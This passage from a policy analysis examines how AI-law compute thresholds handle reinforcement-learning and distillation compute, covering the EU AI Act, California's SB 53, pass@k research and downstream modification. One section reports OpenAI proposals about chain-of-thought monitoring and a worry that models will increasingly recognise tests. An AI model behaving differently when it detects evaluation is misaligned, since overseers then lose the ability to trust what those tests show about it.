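| $5 \times 10^{23}$ | 10% | $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 55% | 5.5% |
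| $5 \times 10^{24}$ | 100% | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 100% | 10% |
| $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 567% | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | 333% | 33% |

Even if the developer used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the total would only reach the EU threshold, and the presumption applies only above it. To pass $10^{26}$, the developer would need about $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of RL, or 19 times as much as it used for pretraining.

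More generally, let *L* be the legal threshold and let *r* be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. The RL stage changes a model's legal status only if pretraining compute is between *L*/(1 + *r*) and *L*. With *r* at 1%, that range under EU law runs from $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, so almost no models fall within it. With *r* at 10%, the range starts at about $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The range becomes wide only when RL compute approaches pretraining compute.

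The EU allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, which makes a small RL stage matter even less. If the developer in the example forgot the RL stage and reported $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, its estimate would be off by 10%, well within the margin. The European Commission still wants providers to count the stage.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a real case with the same pattern. Pretraining its base model used about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold. The RL stage produced the large jump in its AIME accuracy, yet even the upper estimate for that stage, with a rough allowance for attention, would bring the total to only about 35% of the threshold. The largest change in what the model could do therefore added very little to the compute total. This doesn't prove that R1-Zero posed a systemic risk, since a high score on a mathematics exam is not a dangerous capability in itself.

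### Whether a plain sum still tracks capability

In an article with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that the total of pretraining and reasoning-training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute. More pretraining compute generally meant a larger model trained on more data, which made the model more capable. Reasoning training has weakened this relationship because it can add much more capability per FLOP.

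Epoch AI's main example compares GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that thinks longest. The score rises from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. A simple sum of training compute would count reasoning training and pretraining equally, but Epoch AI argues that the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the compute for o1's reasoning training on more pretraining instead.

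The comparison probably overstates the effect of training, because o1 may have started from a different model and the o1-high scores also benefit from extra compute at test time, which no training threshold counts. R1-Zero is better evidence. It supports the argument more strongly than Epoch AI realised, because its RL stage used far less compute than Epoch AI had estimated.

Epoch AI also argues that total training compute will become a worse guide to capability as RL grows. This is less obvious, because a larger RL stage also adds more to the total. A developer that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining can cross the EU threshold with half as much pretraining as before. But the share of compute used for RL now varies between models. When post-training was about 1% of compute for nearly everyone, two models with the same total had gone through roughly the same kind of training.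 Today, one model at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might have had almost no RL, while half of another's compute might have gone to RL. The law treats them alike, but their ability to write software or solve mathematics problems could be very different.

The sum of pretraining and RL compute may also regain some of its value as a measure of capability. If a FLOP of RL adds more capability than a FLOP of pretraining, developers have an incentive to move compute into RL until the advantage disappears. Once a developer has found the best balance, the last FLOP used in either stage adds about the same value, and a plain sum is less misleading. But developers aim for the mix that makes the best product, which may not be the mix that best predicts dangerous capabilities. Some also face constraints that keep them from the best balance, as OpenAI may have with GPT-5. Epoch AI's forecast depends on post-training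 still giving strong returns at larger scales.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem. Epoch AI points out that regulators could adjust the number periodically if pretraining had simply become more efficient. But a single number can't account for a mix of training methods that differs from model to model. A threshold low enough to cover every strong reasoning model would also cover many weaker models trained with the same total compute. It would also miss gains from tools, since a model with access to a coding environment or web search can do more without any extra training. Thresholds based on other quantities might handle some of these problems better, but each has drawbacks.

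### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds, including the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, reply that a threshold is only a first filter, meant to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Other tests can then establish what those models can do. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a model at $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP may be less capable than one at $2 \times 10^{25}$, as long as regulators examine both.

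Epoch AI accepts much of this reply. Developers allocate most of their compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. If that is right, the filter will still catch the leading models, most of which go through both large-scale pretraining and large-scale RL.

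The reply is a better defense of a first filter that catches too many models than of one that misses dangerous ones. Later tests can clear the harmless models that the filter catches. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nothing then triggers those tests. The filter misses a small pretrained model with a powerful RL stage, so the argument depends on whether the law has another way to reach that model.

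In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. It must conclude, using criteria in an annex to the AI Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The Commission could therefore, in principle, designate the model from the worked example.

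Before the Commission can designate a model, it has to find out about it. The Act's legal test is capability, so a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the class whatever its compute. But the Commission explains in a footnote that, until it adopts further rules, only compute can oblige a provider to notify it. A provider has to notify if its model's total training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer whose RL run produces a highly capable model with half that compute has no such duty. The Commission would probably learn what the model could do from its published scores or from people using it. Designation is therefore a useful backstop after release but a weak one during training.

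The Commission could close part of this gap by adopting benchmarks that trigger notification alongside compute, but this seems not to have been a priority for 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year but did not consider work on systemic-risk criteria a priority.

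The pressure for a review came partly from the number of models about to pass the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that dozens would probably do so within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models the Commission has to supervise, but more models that owe their abilities to RL could then stay below it. If the EU threshold were $10^{26}$ FLOP, the model in the worked example would be as far from it as it is from the American ones.

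The state laws define a frontier model by compute alone, so a model trained with under $10^{26}$ operations falls outside the definition regardless of its capabilities. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. For now, the law encourages developers to report serious incidents with such models but doesn't require them to.

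California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. Under the law, it should favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training starts. A raw compute total does well on all three criteria. A total that gave RL extra weight would be harder to defend on each of them, because someone would have to choose the weight, and the right weight might differ between RL runs.

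## Whether reinforcement learning creates capability or draws it out of pretraining

If RL only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, a gate on pretraining might be enough. A developer could estimate what the RL stage would produce by testing the pretrained model with every technique that brings out its abilities. If RL creates new abilities, tests of the pretrained model can't find them, and the RL stage needs its own gate.

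*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as reweighting behaviours that a model can already reach, and creation as expanding what it can reach. The distinction concerns the change in the model's behaviour, not the training method. Both RL and supervised fine-tuning can do either.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". He takes the elicitation view, arguing that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that a measure of prediction can therefore serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

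Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
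| The model OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Forecast | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The differences look small. GPT-3.5 predicted OpenAI's code as well as if it were guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model in the forecast range would do as well as if it were guessing between two. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. But he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to recognise tests more often. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, too fast for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

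He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. The limit would be a precaution against unknown abilities, since no one has shown that a particular danger begins at a particular perplexity.

Pachocki admits several weaknesses in the measure. Laboratories train and test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Some of the data is inherently unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, small reductions in perplexity would correspond to large gains in intelligence. A chain of thought also greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity, which is the weakness that matters most for reasoning RL.

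On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which Anews describes as building on Pachocki's essay. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could change as safety techniques improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the closest approximation OpenAI has to a model's IQ, and would use it alongside other evaluations. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They give no number for that threshold and don't say who would enforce it.

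### Another reading of the same curve

OpenAI's perplexity curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Mowshowitz credits post-training for that improvement and says perplexity misses "at least half the picture". He thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The loss then fell a long way by GPT-6.2.

The flat stretch is also consistent with Pachocki's account. He says that GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, and that OpenAI later drew this ability out to create its reasoning models. The curve can't show which account is right, because pretraining loss would be the same whether RL drew out an old ability or built a new one. Either way, a limit on perplexity alone would have almost entirely missed the move to reasoning models, and the "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal would have had to detect nearly all of the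 progress in those years.

Perplexity can rank two models differently from their test results, as it probably would with GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* found that GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, improved at least as much as the trend from earlier pretraining predicted. Yet OpenAI's launch video showed it doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model 50 times cheaper. A perplexity limit would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3-mini.

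The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of data out of training. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change.

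A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokens held 10% more code on average, a model that scored 0.91 with them would have scored about 0.83 with the old ones. In that case, pretraining improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the curve suggests, and post-training accounts for less of the overall improvement. Outsiders can't check this because the code in the test is private.

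### Comparing models over many attempts

Experiments on smaller models offer more direct evidence, because researchers can test the same model before and after RL. Many of them use a measure called pass@*k*. The model attempts a problem *k* times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If the model has a chance *p* of succeeding on any one attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

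and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of the ten problems on a test. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%, because 256 attempts at a problem almost always include a success. After RL, the model solves seven of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen to 42% because it is much more reliable on the seven, but its pass@256 has fallen to 70% because it can no longer solve the other three.

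Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the models without RL caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model without RL led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

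A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number after bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand. The pretrained model solved 25 grade-school problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test case.

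*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that RL appears to fix. A small Qwen model got them wrong when it always picked its most likely token, and got them right after RL. The researchers then let the original model try each problem 64 times.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved without RL | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

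If the model had the same 23.5% chance on every problem, it would have reached 88% with eight attempts. The lower actual result means some problems were much harder for it than others, but it could still solve every one without RL.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a modest gain from longer training. When the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They attribute this gain to better reasoning, whereas shorter runs had mostly taught the model to format its answers.

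These results support elicitation, but for a limited kind of training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger RL runs would eventually take a model beyond the capabilities of its pretrained version, and they suggest that training in multi-turn environments might do so. Their evidence that the pretrained model could have produced the RL model's reasoning is also thin, because they measured the probability the pretrained model assigned to that reasoning on only two competition problems.

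Even if RL only draws out capabilities the pretrained model already has, post-training can still add new ones through distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its pretrained version at every number of attempts they plotted, because it had learned new reasoning patterns from DeepSeek-R1. Tests of a pretrained model would therefore miss what distillation could add.

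### When RL widens what a model can do

Other researchers have found that RL can increase the number of problems a model solves even with many attempts. The best-known claim, from the title of *ProRL* (2025), is that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work found large gains mainly where the pretrained model rarely succeeded. It also cites later work showing that the comparison with the pretrained model can change when researchers grade the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) objects that reports of new abilities usually depend on restrictive training designs, which steer the model towards known kinds of solution.

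In their own tests, Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The results also depended on the training data, since adding 5,000 programming problems reversed the direction of the change in the Qwen model's pass@1024 on one programming benchmark.

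Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a higher pass@1024 does not prove that RL created a new capability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 on that problem is about 10%. If RL makes the same strategy ten times more common, pass@1024 rises to 64%, though the model has learned no new strategy. RL can also lower the score by suppressing a rare strategy that some problems need. Pass@*k* is most sensitive to problems with a success rate near one in *k*, so the result of a comparison depends on how many such problems the test contains.

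The researchers also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each version of the Qwen model. After RL, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the pretrained model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, the pretrained model always compared every pair of occurrences directly, while the RL model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. These results suggest that RL can add strategies, but 16 samples are too few to show that a strategy is new. A strategy with a 2% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 about 72% of the time.

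Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to the fine-tuning that precedes RL. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions and then applied RL, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly. When they applied RL directly to the checkpoint, both rose. Their explanation is that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little to discover through RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%.

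That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while Yue and colleagues often saw the curves cross later. The weakness of the early checkpoints may also explain the difference, since a model that rarely solves a problem has more room to widen its range, as on BoxNet. The early results were also unreliable because some runs on checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the main figures omit them.

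Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining still shaped what RL could achieve. Direct RL worked less well on harder mathematics problems. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but not its gain from RL, whereas adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning data to pretraining increased that gain substantially. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, without additional pretraining on mathematics, RL could leave a model performing worse than it did after fine-tuning alone.

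Chess makes it easier to see what RL changes, because a program can check every move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies small models that were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned, and then trained with RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL made the models more likely to play correct moves they already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. This is still compatible with elicitation, since the correct moves were not entirely absent before RL, but a tester who sampled a model a few times at that stage would probably have concluded that it couldn't find them.

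Results from short runs may not carry over to the largest ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* argues that training mainly reweights existing behaviour when the model stays close to its starting point. Large RL runs don't necessarily keep the model that close. DeepSeek repeatedly updated the reference model that limited R1-Zero's drift, so R1-Zero could end up far from where it started, and Khatri and colleagues used no reference model.

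The amount of training also matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can't add basic skills missing from pretraining unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. The experiment tested fine-tuning, not RL, but it is a reason to be careful with the word "post-training", which covers stages of very different lengths. Evidence that a brief stage adds little may not apply to one like Cursor's, which took more compute than pretraining.

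The evidence fairly clearly favours the view that short reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics draw capability out of pretraining rather than create it. The question is still open for the long runs in varied environments that leading laboratories now do, because none of these experiments came near that scale.

### Why elicitation can still justify a gate

Even if RL only draws out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, a gate on pretraining may not be enough, because an ability that the model rarely shows can be harmless until RL makes it reliable.

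The line between eliciting an ability and creating it depends on how many attempts one allows. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They count an ability as present if it appears within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. This cutoff is sensible for studying what a model has learned, but it may be wrong for judging danger.

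If a model completes a harmful task once in every thousand attempts, a user would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of success and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. How much protection this low success rate gives depends on the task. If the user can check each result easily and in private, for example by running a program to see whether it breaks into a test computer, 3,000 attempts may take little effort and the model is already dangerous. If each failure takes weeks of laboratory work or alerts the target, the model is of almost no use. In the second case, RL that raised the success rate to 90% would greatly increase the risk, even if every successful attempt resembled one that the pretrained model could have produced.

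Long tasks make this effect larger. If a task has 20 steps and a model completes each one 70% of the time, it finishes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model finishes two times out of three, even though no single step required a new ability.

Rare abilities are also hard to find in a test. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success, and a reliable way to recognise it. That is feasible for short mathematics problems but expensive when each attempt takes hours of work on a computer. The pass@*k* experiments tested mathematics, programming, planning and chess, not the dangerous capabilities a gate would be meant to catch.

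Yue and colleagues compared the success rate of RL-trained models on a single attempt with that of the pretrained model over 256 attempts. The pretrained model's rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for all six RL algorithms they tried. On the elicitation view, RL therefore left much of the pretrained model's capability untapped. A better algorithm or a longer run might bring it out without new pretraining, after the model had already passed a gate on pretraining.

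A developer could reduce this problem by including some RL in the tests of the pretrained model. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@*k* before RL generally had a higher one afterwards, so repeated sampling could give a first indication with less compute. But a short trial run does not show what a longer run could bring out, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments a modest change in the training data reversed the effect on a benchmark. A gate that relied on such tests would have to limit the later RL run to roughly the trial's length and data, or require new tests when the developer went beyond them.

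## Cheap reinforcement learning on released models

A developer can meet every condition on its own training runs and then publish the model's weights, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. Anyone with enough chips can then download the model and continue its training. Those who do this, called downstream modifiers, don't need the developer's permission, and the developer usually can't see what they do, so a gate that binds only the original developer stops working once the weights are published.

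Modifiers can work cheaply because someone else has already paid for pretraining. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that measured post-training techniques by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benchmark improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and many more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The study predates reasoning RL. A fivefold gain would put V3 level, on the benchmark where the gain was measured, with a model trained on about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

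### The one-third rule

In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It calls this an indicative criterion, so it could still find a significant change below that threshold. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as "exceptional circumstances".

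Some developers don't disclose their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces the fraction.

| What the modifier can find out | Line for the modification (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, *C* | *C*/3 |
| Not *C*, but the original model has systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Not *C*, and the original model has no systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |

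The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, and it wanted to treat small and large models equally. The threshold corrects for size, but it also rises with the length of pretraining. For ordinary fine-tuning, a third of the pretraining compute is equivalent to a third of the pretraining tokens. The guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion. A modifier could fine-tune the smaller model on 12 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, but the larger one on only about 3.3 trillion.

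The duties that follow depend on the original model. If it has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. For other models, the duties cover only the modification and consist mostly of technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data. A modifier who releases the result under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duty. Crossing the threshold on a model without systemic risk therefore doesn't by itself require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities.

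Below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the modified model. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible for compliance, even though that provider did not make the change. Orrick argues that the transparency rules lose much of their purpose if nobody updates the documentation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the uncertainty to the AI Act, which doesn't clearly define an AI model. The Commission's AI Office has since published another FAQ, and according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties may also depend on who has operational control of the resulting system.

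The rule also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. Suppose a company releases a model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and an outsider adds an RL run of $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. If the company had done the RL itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the outsider used only a sixth as much compute as the original training, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. The Commission's section on modifiers also doesn't explain how to add up successive modifications by different people.

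### Whether R1 would have crossed the line

Pretraining V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This threshold didn't apply to DeepSeek, because it was training its own model. If an outsider had produced R1-Zero from V3 with the same RL run, the run would have used roughly $7.9 \times 10^{21}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, assuming answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. That is 0.7% to 1.5% of the threshold.

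Better data on answer lengths wouldn't change the result. Epoch AI's early estimate for the same run, which was far too high, comes to only 55% of the line. The whole of R1, including the later training stages and the creation of its fine-tuning data, took about 147,000 GPU-hours. Even if the chips had run at their theoretical 8-bit peak the whole time, they could have done only about $1.05 \times 10^{24}$ operations, still just under the line.

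R1-Zero's run would probably also have stayed under the fallback threshold of $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. But it would have crossed the threshold that the AI Office first proposed, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts at around $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The threshold for anyone modifying V3 rose more than 300-fold between the draft and the final guidelines.

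An outsider could now repeat R1-Zero's RL about 70 to 140 times on V3 without reaching the threshold. At DeepSeek's reported $202,000 per run, renting the chips would cost $14 million to $28 million. The allowance may be larger, because for models without systemic risk the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". If that excludes generating rollouts and running the reference model, only 6 of the 10 FLOP R1-Zero uses per parameter would count, and the outsider could do two-thirds more runs.

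Large companies can exceed the one-third threshold, though. Cursor, for example, may have used almost six times the original compute to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5. The rule applies to companies that modify a model on this scale, but to almost no one who works on the scale of R1.

### California's line for derivatives

California's legislature had tried to address the same problem earlier with SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as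 dangerous.

The bill's threshold was a fixed number of operations. It equaled 30% of the original compute for a base model trained with exactly $10^{26}$ operations, which is close to the Commission's one-third threshold, but only 6% for a base model trained with five times as much compute. It would not have applied to V3, which was far too small to be a covered model.

SB 1047 was clearer than the EU guidelines about modifications below the threshold. It treated the modified model as a derivative of the original and required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This closed the gap that Orrick describes, but it made developers of open models responsible for training they could not see or stop.

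SB 53, the law California adopted in 2025, sets no separate compute threshold for derivative models. It counts compute used for RL on "a preceding foundation model", but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than $10^{26}$ operations to train the model. On the most natural reading, an outsider who adds a small RL run to a released frontier model has not used that much compute and has no duties under the act. The original developer's duties don't extend to the outsider's version either.

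### What small budgets have bought

In 2025, several teams improved released models with reinforcement learning on small budgets. One of the cheapest projects was TinyZero, in which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced R1-Zero's style of training on a small model for under $30. The model learned to check and revise its attempts at Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Success at one arithmetic game is weak evidence of what else the model could do.

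The Agentica project's *DeepScaleR* (2025) applied RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The team used about 40,000 mathematics problems and raised the limit on answer length in steps, from 8,000 tokens to 24,000, so the early part of the run needed less compute. Weibo's *VibeThinker-1.5B* (2025) combined supervised fine-tuning with RL on a small Qwen mathematics model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used no RL. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models, and lengthened the fine-tuned model's reasoning at test time.

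The next table compares the three with the pretraining of their Qwen base models. The compute figures are upper bounds, calculated as if every chip had run at its 16-bit peak, and VibeThinker's also assumes H800 chips at $2 per GPU-hour. The Commission's guidelines give about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for training a model with 1.54 billion parameters, the same size as the smallest of these base models, on 18 trillion tokens.

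| Project | Reported budget | 2024 AIME, before and after | Most compute possible (FLOP) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | about 7 H100 hours | 26.7% → 56.7% | $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.0007% |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 A100 hours, $4,500 | 28.8% → 43.1% | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.6% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | $7,800 | 6.7% → 80.3% | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 8% |

All three stayed far below a third, even on the impossible assumption that no chip was ever idle. VibeThinker scored slightly higher on this exam than the original R1, a model more than 400 times its size.

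These gains look much smaller on broader tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, VibeThinker scored about 47% and R1 scored 71.5%. The s1 model gained 30 points on the AIME but only about 11 on GPQA Diamond. A small model can learn to do competition mathematics very well without acquiring a larger model's knowledge. The AIME is also a small test, with 30 problems a year, so DeepScaleR's 14-point gain amounts to about four more problems.

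Some of the gain may not come from the training signal. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The researchers concluded that RL was bringing out habits the Qwen model had learned in pretraining. Results from Qwen models, which many of the cheap projects use, are therefore a poor guide to what the same budget would achieve with other models.

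The evidence shows that a few thousand dollars of reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance on problems with checkable answers. It doesn't show that the same money buys general capability, or help with biological weapons, where no simple program can score the attempt. Finding flaws in software is more worrying because a program can often check whether an attack worked. The EU line also permits spending $20 million on a model of V3's size or larger, and a cheap run on a small model doesn't show what that would achieve.

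### Why distillation escapes the count

An outsider can benefit from RL without running it, by distilling a student model from a teacher that has already been through RL. The teacher may have made millions of attempts, most of them failures, to discover which ways of reasoning work. The student is trained mainly on the successes, and learns from every token of them instead of from a single score at the end of each attempt.

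DeepSeek compared the two methods in its R1 paper. It ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% when fine-tuned on R1's outputs instead. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on each sample twice, the fine-tuning took about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or less than 0.05% of the model's pretraining compute.

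Epoch AI divides the compute used in distillation into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce its outputs, and training the student. Most policies count only the student's training. The EU's systemic-risk total also includes the compute for running the teacher, unless its outputs are public. So if someone posts R1's answers online, anyone who later trains a student on them doesn't have to count the compute used to produce them.

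There are good reasons not to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. The developer of a closed model may not disclose how much compute it took, in which case the modifier couldn't report it. One teacher can also have thousands of students. If the teacher's full total counted toward each of them, a tiny model fine-tuned on a few hundred answers from a frontier model would count as a frontier model. New York's distillation rule, since deleted, covered every model distilled from a frontier model, so it didn't require counting the teacher's compute.

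The omission still gives developers a reason to choose methods that don't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that techniques which raise capability while saving training compute could let developers avoid a threshold's duties. Distillation is especially hard to include because the compute was used on another model, often at another company.

### A lower line and its costs

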